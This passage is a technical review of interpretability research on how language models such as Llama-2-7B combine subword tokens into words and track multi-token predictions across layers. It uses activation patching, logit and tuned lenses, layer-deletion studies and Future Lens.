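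### Canonicity and what the model predicts

Busigin and Pinter wanted to know which components determine whether a split succeeds. They define success by high canonicity, which in Llama-2-7B they measure after layer 30:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\big(h^{30}_{\text{split}},\ h^{30}_{\text{single}}\big)$$

Layer 30 is the second-to-last of the 32 layers. The last layer reshapes the state to predict the next token, and similarity there is a weaker indicator of behaviour.

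Canonicity predicts how similarly the model treats the split word and the whole one. Busigin and Pinter ranked all splits by canonicity. In the top fifth, which averaged 0.97, the split word led to the same most likely next token as the single-token word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth, which averaged 0.65. Across all splits, the rank correlation between canonicity and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the next-token distributions was −0.86.

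Two examples show what failure looks like. Busigin and Pinter took them from the words with the largest gap between their best and worst splits:

| Word | Input | Canonicity | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown | One token | | in, on, below |
| | sh + own | 0.96 | in, on, below |
| | show + n | 0.29 | ights, roll, eth |
| median | One token | | household, income, sal |
| | med + ian | 0.92 | et, income, of |
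| | media + n | 0.26 | ation, in, ama |

As with "advance" and "d", the model treats the last letter as the start of a new word, such as "nights".

Low canonicity doesn't always mean that the model has failed to recognize the word, since a state can differ from the single-token state and still support the right behaviour. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) gave instruction-tuned models text with randomly sampled splits, and the models kept up to 93.4% of their usual performance across 20 benchmarks. Part of this is probably because whole sentences provide context that an isolated word lacks. Zheng and colleagues also found that base models understand unusual splits but treat them as misspellings and try to continue in the same style. A base model's next-token distribution could therefore shift even when it has recognized the word.

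### Pairs that share a token

Whether a split succeeds depends on both of its tokens. To separate their effects, Busigin and Pinter paired a successful split with a failed one that shares either its first or its last token. The numbers in brackets are canonicity:

| Shared token | Successful | Failed | What the pair holds constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | The value vectors that attention can read from position 1 |
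| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | The token embedding at position 2 |

"Poor" and "error" both end in the token "or", so only information about the first token can explain why their canonicity differs. "Folder" and "food" both start with the token "fo", so the explanation has to involve the second token. Llama-2-7B had 6,409 pairs with the same last token and 6,254 with the same first token, and canonicity differed by at least 0.30 within each pair.

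The experiment copies one activation from the successful run into the failed one and lets the model finish. With the attention output of "po" and "or" inserted into the run on "err" and "or", the question is whether the model ends up with "poor". The score is the share of the possible improvement that the patch achieves:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

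Every $c$ here is the similarity at layer 30 to the single-token state of the successful word, so for this pair $c_{\text{failed}}$ compares the failed run with "poor" and not with "error". The averages are about 0.43 for the failed run and 0.95 for the successful one. If a patch closes 53% of the gap, the similarity rises to

$$0.43 + 0.53 \times (0.95 - 0.43) \approx 0.71$$

A patch that closes half the gap therefore leaves the state far from both starting points. The state partly resembles "poor", but much less than it does in the successful run.

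### What happens at layer 1

Before layer 1 (the second layer), patching any component at position 2 had no effect in pairs with the same last token. The attention and MLP outputs at position 2 gave these results:

| Patched component | Same last token | Same first token |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention output | 53% of the gap | 1% |
| Layer 1 MLP output | At most 28% | 53% |

Layer 1 attention closed more of the gap in the "poor" and "error" pairs than any other single component. The MLPs had a smaller, more spread-out effect on these pairs, peaking at 28% at layer 2.

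In the "folder" and "food" pairs, patching attention changed almost nothing, because attention's output was already nearly the same in both runs (an average cosine of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens). The difference between success and failure arose in the MLP. Busigin and Pinter report that only the layer 1 MLP patch produced a meaningful reconstruction. The MLP's output also identifies the second token, so the patch could supply "lder" to a run that lacked it, but if that were enough, patching the layer 0 MLP's output should have worked too.

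They describe the process in two steps. Attention delivers a signal about the first token, and the MLP combines it with the second.

Their controls suggest that this is more than ordinary reading of the previous token. They applied the layer 1 attention patch to word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", which share a last word but don't form a single word. These sequences have no single-token version, so they measured similarity to the successful run's final-position state at layer 30. On this measure, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary sequences and 50.8% for split words.

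The patches also changed the model's predictions. With the attention patch, the most likely next token in the failed run matched that of the source word's single-token version in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. Successful splits matched in 60.4% of cases, so the patch closed 42% of the gap between failed and successful splits. An attention patch from an unrelated word closed 1%. The MLP patch gave similar results.

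### Three attention heads

Most of the attention effect came from three of the layer's heads. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, more than the sum of those two effects, so the heads seem to work together.

The effect depends almost entirely on the value vectors at position 1. Patching the queries, keys or attention patterns made very little difference. The heads attend to the first token in both runs, so attention weights alone, such as those Kaplan and colleagues measured, can't be used to distinguish a successful split from a failed one.

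The three heads do not write the finished word. Their output has an average cosine of 0.053 with the embedding of the single-token word, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. This small alignment correlates moderately with success (rank correlation 0.52), so it isn't random. Busigin and Pinter interpret it as a weak nudge in the word's direction, which the MLP then uses.

### Removing and scaling the MLP's output

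Two further tests change the MLP within a single successful run. Setting the layer 1 MLP's output at position 2 to zero reduced canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP, though removing the layer 0 output caused a similar drop. After layer 3, removing any one MLP output left canonicity above 0.93.

The drop to 0.78 is substantial, but 0.78 is still well above the 0.43 of the failed runs. The layer 1 MLP contributes more than the others but isn't indispensable, and later layers may partly make up for its absence.

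Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the MLP's output by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at the normal value of 1, then declined. Scaling the output only at the first token had almost no effect, which indicates that the model combines the tokens at the last one.

### Words of up to six tokens

For longer words, Busigin and Pinter used pairs that differ only in the first token, such as "anticipation" ("ant", "ic", "ipa", "tion") and "participation" ("part", "ic", "ipa", "tion"). They patched the whole hidden state at the last position, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer where patching closed 80% of the gap.

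That was layer 2 for two tokens, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. The third token adds about three layers, and each further token adds less than one. The distance to the differing token also matters, since layer 3 was enough when three-token words differed in the middle token instead of the first.

One reason is that the middle tokens pass information along. To test this, Busigin and Pinter replaced the states at the middle positions of the successful run with those from the failed run. Both runs have the same tokens there, so any damage must come from what those positions had picked up about the first token. Each position mattered for a window of two or three layers, which moved about one layer deeper with each successive position.

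Replacing all the middle states at once reduced canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. The 21% drop is a bigger effect than it seems, because canonicity doesn't fall to zero even for the wrong word. In the two-token pairs, the failed runs still had a similarity of about 0.43 to the other word, or 45% of the successful runs' score. If the floor is similar for longer words, canonicity could fall by at most a little over half. The rest of the information about the first token probably reaches the last position directly.

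The joint effect in five-token words was 1.6 times the sum of the separate effects. When one relay fails, the others partly compensate, which may be why additional tokens require so few extra layers.

### Twelve models

Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiments on twelve models with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The two steps appeared in the same order in every model, but the number of layers they took varied widely between models. Positional encoding, which is how a model represents token order, was the only feature they examined that separated the models that took few layers from those that took many.

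GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT use learned absolute positions, meaning that they add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position, so that attention scores reflect the distance between two tokens. ALiBi lowers the score in proportion to the distance. The table gives the first layer at which patching the last token's state closes 80% of the gap, for eight of the models:

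| Model | Positions | Layers in total | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT2-XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

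The paper summarizes this as 1 to 5 layers for rotary models and 5 to 10 for models with learned positions. The 5-to-10 range is for two-token words. The 1-to-5 range is wide enough to include three-token words, since all six rotary models needed only 1 to 3 layers for two-token words.

Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that a rotary head can pick out the previous token precisely in a single step, while a model with learned positions must first identify which token that is. This explanation does not fit easily with Kamoda and colleagues' finding that a head in the first layer of GPT-2 already favours nearby tokens likely to form a word. In GPT2-Large and GPT2-XL, patching the state after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. Either the larger GPT-2 models differ from the smallest one, or attending to the right token in the first layer isn't enough to transfer what the later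 layers need.

GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B offer the closest comparison. They share a tokenizer, a training corpus and an activation function, but the patch after layer 1 closed 82.8% of the gap in GPT-J and 4.0% in GPT-Neo. They also differ in size, and the minimum difference within a GPT-Neo pair was 0.05, which makes GPT-Neo's percentages less reliable. Training the same model twice and changing only the positional encoding would be a much better test than comparing existing models.

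The layer and component that combine the parts also depend on how a model's layers are arranged. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind notes, in a post on how models recall facts, that Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel. An MLP in Pythia therefore can't use the output of attention from the same layer, so the combination has to happen in a later layer. The steps occur in the same order in all twelve models, but "layer 1" is the result for Llama-2-7B.

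### Predicting failure from early layers

If the outcome depends on the first few layers, it should be possible to predict it there. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and computed the direction between their average states:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\|\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}\|}$$

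A new split's score is the projection of its last-subword state onto $\hat{d}$. For isolated words at layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, a randomly chosen successful split scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one 94% of the time (an AUROC of 0.94). The AUROC was 0.97 when the direction was fitted and tested on words in Wikipedia sentences, and 0.91 when it was fitted on isolated words and tested on new words in sentences. Across the twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in context.

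A tool built on this could flag a badly read word before the model generates anything. It would be less accurate on ordinary splits than in the test, because the test left out the middle 60%, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart.

The probe may also rely partly on the identity of the last token. Many of the failed examples end in a single letter, such as "n" or "d", which often begins a new word. Busigin and Pinter tested each word with a probe that had not been trained on it, but training and test words could share a final letter. However, accuracy rose over the first layers, which suggests that joining the tokens adds information beyond what the last token provides.

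### Why patching and readouts give different depths

For Llama-2-7B, the methods put the joining at quite different depths:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Attention to the previous subword | Higher than for single-token words in layers 1–2 |
| Patching the last token's state | 80% of the gap closed by layer 2 (two tokens) to layer 6 (six tokens) |
| Asking the model to repeat the word | Best with states from layers 5–7 |
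| Finding the nearest input embedding | Best around layer 15 |

Different numbering conventions could explain a one-layer difference between these results, but not a ten-layer difference. The results disagree mostly because the methods test for different things.

Patching shows when the last position has enough information for the remaining layers to join the word's parts, even if the parts are still separate. Suppose the state after layer 2 held "po" and "or" side by side. Copying it into the failed run would still produce "poor" by layer 30, because the later layers would join the two as they do in the successful run. A readout doesn't let the later layers join the parts in this way. It succeeds only if the state already resembles the word's input embedding or is something the model can interpret at its input.

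Google DeepMind's work on athletes' names shows both stages in one model. The team asked Pythia-2.8B which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. Attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the tokens of the name at its last position. For two-token names, the result is close to a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, and a linear classifier can't yet predict the sport from it. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then turn this sum into a representation of the athlete, and by layer 6 the classifier predicts the sport with about 90% accuracy. Replacing all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages reduced accuracy only slightly. In this model, patching would therefore place the joining at layer 1 or 2, while a readout would place it at around layer 6.

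Such a long second stage is compatible with the removal tests in Llama-2-7B. No single MLP beyond layer 3 made much difference to canonicity, but removing MLPs one at a time would miss processing shared across several layers. The canonicity measurements also allow for later processing, since in all twelve models the similarity between the split and single-token states predicted behaviour better with depth, up to about the second-to-last layer.

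It is usually best to report two depths, one at which the last position no longer depends on the other subwords and one at which a given readout can identify the word. In Llama-2-7B, the first is about layer 2 for two-token words. The second varies with the readout as much as with the model.

### Retrieval or composition

Kaplan and colleagues think that once attention has gathered a word's subwords, the MLPs retrieve a stored representation of the word, as if from a dictionary. Busigin and Pinter argue against discrete retrieval of this kind, because canonicity changed smoothly when they scaled the MLP's output. They reason that a lookup should produce a threshold or a step.

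The scaling test can't settle this because it multiplies the MLP's output after the nonlinear function has acted. Even if the MLP were a perfect dictionary that returned the vector $v$ for "po" followed by "or" and nothing for any other pair, scaling would make the state $m + \alpha v$, which would still change smoothly with $\alpha$. The result shows that later layers respond gradually to the strength of the MLP's output, but not how the MLP computed it. A better test would change the MLP's input by gradually blending the attention signal from "err" into the one from "po", and check whether the output jumps.

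The model needs some kind of stored knowledge in either case. A second Google DeepMind post uses names to explain why. A neuron that responds to a plain sum of first-name and surname vectors cannot respond to both of the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. The model therefore needs a nonlinear step that recognizes particular combinations.

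The simplest way to do this would be with neurons that each detect a combination directly, and the team tested for it. For a neuron with activation $E$, they computed

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael, other}) - E(\text{other, Jordan}) + E(\text{other, other})$$

where "other" stands for a different name in that place. The result is 0 if the two names contribute independently. If the neuron is active at 1 for the full name and at 0 otherwise, it is 1. Many neurons that influenced the predicted sport had positive values, but in the median case only about 23% of the effect arose in the neuron's own activation function. Earlier MLPs had already computed the rest. Cutting the connections between the MLPs also reduced performance, so the lookup doesn't happen in a single step.

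The team then ruled out a strict two-stage process, in which early MLPs give every name, known or unknown, a distinctive code and later MLPs use that code to look up facts. Under that process, a classifier for the sport should do no better than chance until the lookup begins. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with the largest step between layers 4 and 5, and known names produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones from the start. The team considers a looser version plausible but very hard to disprove.

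This favours a middle position, at least for names. The weights store which combinations matter, as a dictionary does, but the model builds its answer over several layers rather than retrieving a finished entry. Regular but very rare words such as "unphotographable" would be a good test. A model that depends on stored entries should fail on them, while one that composes words from meaningful parts should do nearly as well as on common words.

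### Words with no single-token version

The main limitation of Busigin and Pinter's study is that it tested only words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. They say their method can't establish whether the same mechanism handles words that are always split, such as rare words, technical terms and many names.

There is some evidence that models begin joining the tokens of natural sequences in their early layers. Attention to the other tokens comes very early both for the natural two-token words that Kaplan and colleagues studied, where they measured it in layers 1 and 2 of Llama-2-7B, and for athletes' names in Pythia-2.8B. But the names came from athletes whose sport Pythia-2.8B already predicted with more than 50% probability, so they provide little evidence about names that a model barely knows. Nobody has shown that heads 24, 27 and 28 play the same role for natural words in Llama-2-7B.

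The comparison with "the cat" and "a cat" suggests a way to find out, because Busigin and Pinter measured similarity to the successful run's own late state, which exists for any sequence. If a tokenizer splits "kindness" and "darkness" into two tokens with the same ending, the layer 1 attention patch could be tried on them directly. The result would show where information about the first subword arrives, but a separate test, such as asking the model to repeat the word, would be needed to show that the model had put the word together correctly.

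## Tracking a word as the model writes it

While a model writes "unhappiness", the hidden state at each position starts as the embedding of the token just read and ends as a prediction of the next one. Anyone who decodes a middle layer therefore needs to know which of the two it mostly represents. Decoding successive layers can also show the layer at which each subword becomes the leading candidate.

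### From the current token to the next

A hidden state also has to serve later positions, as *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) sets out. Let $\ell_j$ be the training loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ the model's parameters as used at position $i$. No position can affect an earlier one, so the gradient of the total loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \Big( \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j \Big)$$

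At "un", the first term improves the prediction of "h", and the second improves the keys and values that later positions read from "un". Both act on the same hidden state, which may therefore contain information that helps predict "appiness" but not "h". A readout of the next token may not show this information.

*Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) measures where the change from current to next token happens. Its main model, Gemma-2-2B, has 26 layers and tied embeddings, so the same matrix can be used to look for both tokens. The researchers applied the logit lens to 1,000 Wikitext sequences and counted how often the five best matches at each layer included the token just read or the one that followed it. The next token began to appear more often than the current one at around layer 17.

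They also placed each state on the line between the two tokens' embeddings, $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$. Written out, the measure is

$$s^l = \frac{(h^l - e_{\text{in}})\cdot(e_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{in}})}{\|e_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{in}}\|^2}$$

The measure is 0 at the current token's embedding and 1 at the next token's. A value of 0.5 is ambiguous because, if the two embeddings are perpendicular and equally long, a state with no similarity to either also scores 0.5. The measure should therefore be read alongside the separate cosines. In models with separate input and output matrices, such as Mistral-7B, $e_{\text{out}}$ should come from the output matrix. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed the same kind of change at other depths.

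A single layer number hides large differences between tokens. These are decodings from one Wikipedia passage, slightly simplified:

| State at | Next token in the text | Layers 0–6 | Layers 14–17 | Layers 18–20 | Layers 21–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| musical | chord | musical | musical | musical | instrument |
| chord | into | chord | itself | into | into |
| into | the | into | unrelated fragments | individual, separate | its |

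The state at "chord" already decodes to the next token at layer 18, while the state at "musical" still decodes to "musical" at layer 20. The last column also shows a weakness of counting matches with the text. At "musical", the model seems to predict "instrument", so the state has turned into a prediction, but it never matches the actual next token, "chord". Comparing each layer with the model's final prediction would avoid this problem.

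The shift is consistent with the mid-layer decline in whole-word decoding in Llama-2-7B. The unrelated fragments in the table show only that a state resembles no vocabulary vector, not that it contains no information.

Lys and colleagues suspect that leftover information about the current token interferes with prediction. They trained GPT-2-style models of 150 million parameters with a learned gate that weakens the residual path, and accuracy on four text collections rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points. After training, the gate acted at the final layer. Gains this small are weak evidence that the leftover information does much harm.

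### Recording when each subword emerges

One pass over "She could not hide her unhappiness" is enough to follow the word. At "her", apply a lens to every layer and note the rank $r_l$ of "un" among all vocabulary tokens. Do the same for "h" at "un" and for "appiness" at "h". Each subword then has two layers worth recording:

$$l_{\text{first}} = \min\{\,l : r_l = 1\,\}, \qquad l_{\text{final}} = \min\{\,l : r_{l'} = 1 \text{ for all } l' \ge l\,\}$$

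Suppose "h" ranks first at layer 3, falls to tenth at layer 4 and returns to first for good at layer 19. Then $l_{\text{first}}$ is 3 and $l_{\text{final}}$ is 19. The ranking at layer 3 may be a coincidence, so a study that reports only $l_{\text{first}}$ can make a prediction look settled long before it is. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) tracks both layers in GPT-2 with the logit lens. The correct next token typically appeared around the middle layers, and later layers mostly raised its probability.

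Ranks can jump when two candidates are nearly tied. A continuous alternative, which *LLM-Microscope* (2025) uses, is the prediction error at each layer:

$$E_i^l = -\log p_i^l(w_{i+1})$$

Here $p_i^l$ is the lens's distribution at position $i$, and $w_{i+1}$ is the next token. A probability of 0.5 for that token gives an error of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

A subword has an $l_{\text{final}}$ only if the model's actual output ranks it first. Dropping the other subwords biases the sample toward predictable words, so it is worth reporting how many are dropped at each position.

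### Four proposed stages

Curves like these often have a similar shape across models. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that the layers fall into four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Nearby tokens combine into words and names | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | The model builds up meaning in context | Probes for word meaning do best, while the next token is still uncertain |
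| Prediction ensembling | Features turn into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | The model removes features it no longer needs | Neurons that suppress particular tokens dominate |

The idea came from experiments in which Lad and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, or swapped the order of two adjacent layers. They then compared the next-token predictions with those of the intact model. Without retraining, models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, but the damage depended heavily on the layer. Removing or swapping the first layer left the predictions close to random in every model. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage, and swapping did less than deletion.

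Belrose and colleagues had earlier found a similar tolerance when they deleted layers from a model. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other barely raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

A model's sensitivity to deleting a layer is weak evidence of whether that layer joins subwords. Without its first layer, a model would fail on "table" as a single token just as it would on "ta" and "ble". Lad and colleagues treat this layer as an extension of the embedding. Attention patterns are better evidence for their first stage. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, head 5 of layer 2 moves information from the earlier tokens of four-token words to the last one. The deletion experiment would test detokenization if it compared the damage at the last token of split words with the damage at single-token words.

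The evidence for the second stage is a mismatch between two readouts. A probe that judged whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences did best in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave a very uncertain next-token distribution. But the probe's accuracy stayed roughly between 50% and 65%, and guessing gives 50%. Some of the apparent uncertainty may also come from the logit lens itself, which reads middle layers poorly in several models.

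For the last two stages, Lad and colleagues looked at what individual MLP neurons add to the output. If $a$ is a neuron's activation and $w_{\text{out}}$ the vector it writes into the hidden state, its direct effect on the logits is

$$\Delta\,\text{logits} \approx a\, w_{\text{out}} W_U$$

apart from the final normalization. Prediction neurons strongly raise a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower a few. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth. After that, suppression neurons outnumber them.

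Lad and colleagues ran a test that comes close to tracking a word as the model writes it. They trained probes on the activations of 32 neurons, in 24-token contexts, to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own predictions. The test counted both whole words like "king" and suffixes that complete a word, so it doesn't isolate subwords.

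Lad and colleagues caution that the stage boundaries are approximate, and the version published a year later, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), presents the stages as a hypothesis. They also caution that averages over many tokens may hide what happens at particular kinds of token. Subwords may be one such kind. At the "h" of "unhappiness", the model has to combine "un" with "h" and also predict "appiness", so the stages may fall at different depths there than at an ordinary word.

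### Neurons that write out a word

Retokenization, the conversion of an internal word into its next token, should be visible in the last layers. In 2022, researchers described neurons that seem to do this. Their models had 16 to 64 layers and used SoLU, an activation function designed to make single neurons easier to interpret. One neuron in the last layer fires on the token "st" and raises the probability of "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers" as "st", "rag" and "glers". Another fires on "n" and raises the probability of "app", the next token in "nappies".

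The formula above gives nearly the whole effect of a last-layer neuron on the prediction, because no later layer can change what the neuron adds. The researchers compared such neurons to extra entries in the output vocabulary that are available only after certain tokens. They also saw a symmetry with the early layers, where other neurons fire on the last token of a word, such as the "ing" of "Trending".

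They describe this work as exploratory and say they are not very confident in most of their interpretations of single neurons. They do not report how many late neurons behave this way. They had missed most of these findings in ordinary models, so it is unclear how easily the same neurons could be found there.

The "st" neuron also has two possible explanations. It might respond to an internal representation of "stragglers", or it might promote "rag" after "st" because "rag" is a common continuation. Only the first is retokenization in the full sense. One could test between them by collecting sentences in which "st" begins different words and comparing the neuron's activation at "st". A neuron that converts the word into tokens should fire mainly where the context makes "stragglers" likely. Setting its output to zero should lower the probability of "rag" in those sentences and change little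 in the others.

### Facts that take several tokens

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model predicts each token of a factual answer across its layers. They grouped the 9,218 facts in the MQuAKE dataset by whether the answer has one, two or three tokens. A typical prompt is "The Statue of Liberty is located in", with the answer "New York City". For each answer token, they applied a tuned lens to every layer and recorded the first layer at which the token reached a given rank. The main results cover only answers the model got right.

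In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the tokens of three-token answers first ranked at the top at these average depths:

| Token of the answer | Average layer |
|---|---|
| First | about 27 |
| Second | about 20 |
| Third | about 12 |

GPT2-XL, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B also needed the most layers for the first token. Recording the last time a token crossed each rank, which excludes early crossings that happened by chance, gave qualitatively similar results.

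These layer numbers measure depth in the model, not time. The model runs through all 32 layers for every token it writes, and the third token emerges at layer 12 of its own pass.

Single-token answers emerged at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama-3-8B, while the first token of a multi-token answer emerged at about layer 25 in both. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model may have to predict the rest of the answer before it can produce the first token. Frequency may also contribute, because tokenizers give single tokens mainly to common names, which are probably easier to recall.

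Wrong answers are some evidence against the anticipation account. Gupta and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5, to mark where each incorrect answer ended. In two-token answers the second token still needed fewer layers than the first, but the first token of a multi-token answer no longer needed more layers than a single-token answer. The anticipation account would predict that it did, because the model should have to anticipate the rest of a wrong name as much as the rest of a right one. Gupta and colleagues suspect that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort.

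### Whether the first token settles the answer

The tokens "New", "York" and "City" emerge at layers 27, 20 and 12. An attention head in layer 12 reads the states that earlier positions had after layer 11. If the model settles on the whole answer at layer 27 while choosing "New", layer 12 of a later position can't read that result directly and receives it only through the written token. The early emergence of "City" must therefore depend on the tokens already written and on whatever earlier positions had computed by layer 11.

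This doesn't rule out that the model already represents the answer by layer 11 without yet predicting "New". The layer numbers are also averages, so for some prompts the first token may emerge much earlier than layer 27.

The predictability of later tokens could also explain these numbers. "City" is a likely continuation of "New York" whether or not the sentence is about the Statue of Liberty, and Gupta and colleagues themselves describe later tokens as easier to predict given the first.

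Their prompt counts also support this. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the averages cover 409 prompts at the first token, 846 at the second and 924 at the third. At least 515 of the prompts in the third average, more than half, are therefore missing from the first. This is probably because the model was given the correct beginning of the answer even where it would have begun differently. In those cases it can't have chosen this answer beforehand, yet the average for the third token is still only about 12.

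Gupta and colleagues did not run a control that separates a settled answer from easier later tokens. Several would help, provided that every position uses the same prompts:

| Control | If the answer was settled early | If later tokens are only easier |
|---|---|---|
| Put "New York" in a neutral sentence without the question | "City" emerges later than in the answer | "City" emerges at the same depth |
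| Force an unrelated first token, such as "San" | The continuation emerges later than in a chosen answer | An equally predictable continuation emerges just as early |
| Compare with ordinary tokens of equal frequency and final probability | Answer tokens emerge earlier | Both emerge at the same depth |
| Use answers with the same first token, such as "New York" and "New Delhi" | Both second tokens emerge early | The less common continuation emerges later |

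Activation patching could go further by testing whether the position that predicts the first token also passes on information that selects the second. The test needs two questions whose answers begin with "New", one continuing with "York" and the other with "Delhi". Researchers would copy the states at the last token of the Delhi question, at all layers, to the last token of the New York question, then let the model continue after "New". If the model now writes "Delhi", the patched position did pass on such information, though it could be about the subject of the question rather than a finished answer. If the model still writes "York", it can select the second token from the question and the word "New" without relying on what that position stored.

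### How the lens changes the layer numbers

All of these depths depend on the readout method. Gupta and colleagues compared the two common lenses in the early layers and got nearly opposite results. With the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. With the logit lens, most early predictions were rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues think this is because the logit lens fails to decode early states, since nearly the whole vocabulary is rare tokens.

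Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses, which later layers revise. But if a tuned lens could extract nothing useful from a state, it would also predict frequent tokens, because it is trained to match the model's output. To test for this, they retrained the lens and cut the influence of "the" on the training loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most common early prediction, which makes it less likely that the result is purely an artefact of the lens's training, at least for that token.

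Token frequency can affect the rankings when the target is a word or a name. If an answer contains "of", the tuned lens may rank that token first in an early layer because "of" is common, even if the layer holds no information about the answer. Averages by token position should therefore compare tokens of similar frequency.

The tuned lens can also do some of the predicting itself. At the embedding, its input is the vector for a single token, such as "York". The learned matrix and bias can turn that vector into the most likely next token, much as a table of word pairs would. If "City" ranks first at this stage, the transformer's layers have contributed nothing yet. Later subwords are often predictable from the token before them, so this effect would make them seem to emerge early. The retraining test doesn't address this effect, but reporting how many tokens the lens already ranks first at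 the embedding would show how large it is.

The logit lens can't learn such continuations. It is also better for following the current token, as Lys and colleagues did, because a tuned lens may discard that token and make the shift appear too early. However, the logit lens can miss information that a middle layer holds in different coordinates, which makes tokens appear too late.

Gupta and colleagues also ran early-exit experiments, measuring how often the top prediction at an intermediate layer matched the final one. In early layers, the match rate was much higher for the later tokens of an answer. Because they read the intermediate predictions with the same tuned lens, this is not an independent check on the layer depths.

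Their activation patching experiment doesn't depend on the lens. They took a model's state at the answer position of a sentiment question, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", and copied it into a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B, this switch happened near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama-3-8B the two layers didn't match, partly because the lens also ranked "neutral", which wasn't an option, among the top candidates.

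The same design would work for subwords. An experimenter could copy the state at "h" in "her unhappiness" into a sentence where "h" begins another word, one layer at a time, and record the first layer whose copied state makes the model write "appiness". As with the joining of subwords, patching may give an earlier layer than the lens.

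## Measuring how much of a word is present before it is written

In "She could not hide her unhappiness", the model's final state at "her" has to predict only "un", but the states there may also contain information about the later tokens "h" and "appiness". Researchers measure this information by predicting later tokens from a single hidden state. These predictions can be correct even if the model hasn't chosen a word, so a correct prediction still needs an explanation.

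### Future Lens

Pal and colleagues worked with GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers and hidden states with 4,096 entries. After the text "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New York City". They took the state $h_T^l$ at "in" and tried to forecast the token at distance $N$, where $N=0$ is the next token ("New"), $N=1$ is "York" and $N=2$ is "City". They compared four methods at distances up to $N=3$:

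| Method | How it makes the forecast | Correct at $N=1$, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | Scores all 50,400 tokens directly from the state | about 25% |
| Linear map to a later state | Predicts the final state $N$ positions later, then applies the model's own last step | about 25% |
| Fixed prompt | Copies the state into an unrelated prompt and lets the model continue | about 20% |
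| Learned prompt | Does the same with a prompt of ten trained vectors | about 49% |

The percentages are averages of the paper's separate results for short and long tokens, weighted by how common each group was. A baseline bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it, reached 20.1%.

The fixed prompts were generic phrases such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". The state replaces the one at the prompt's last position $M$, in the same layer it came from. For distances beyond the next token, the experimenters also feed in the tokens that GPT-J wrote in the original text:

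$$\hat{y}_{M+N} = G\big(c_1, \dots, c_M,\ x_{T+1}, \dots, x_{T+N} \,\big\|\, h_M^l := h_T^l\big)$$

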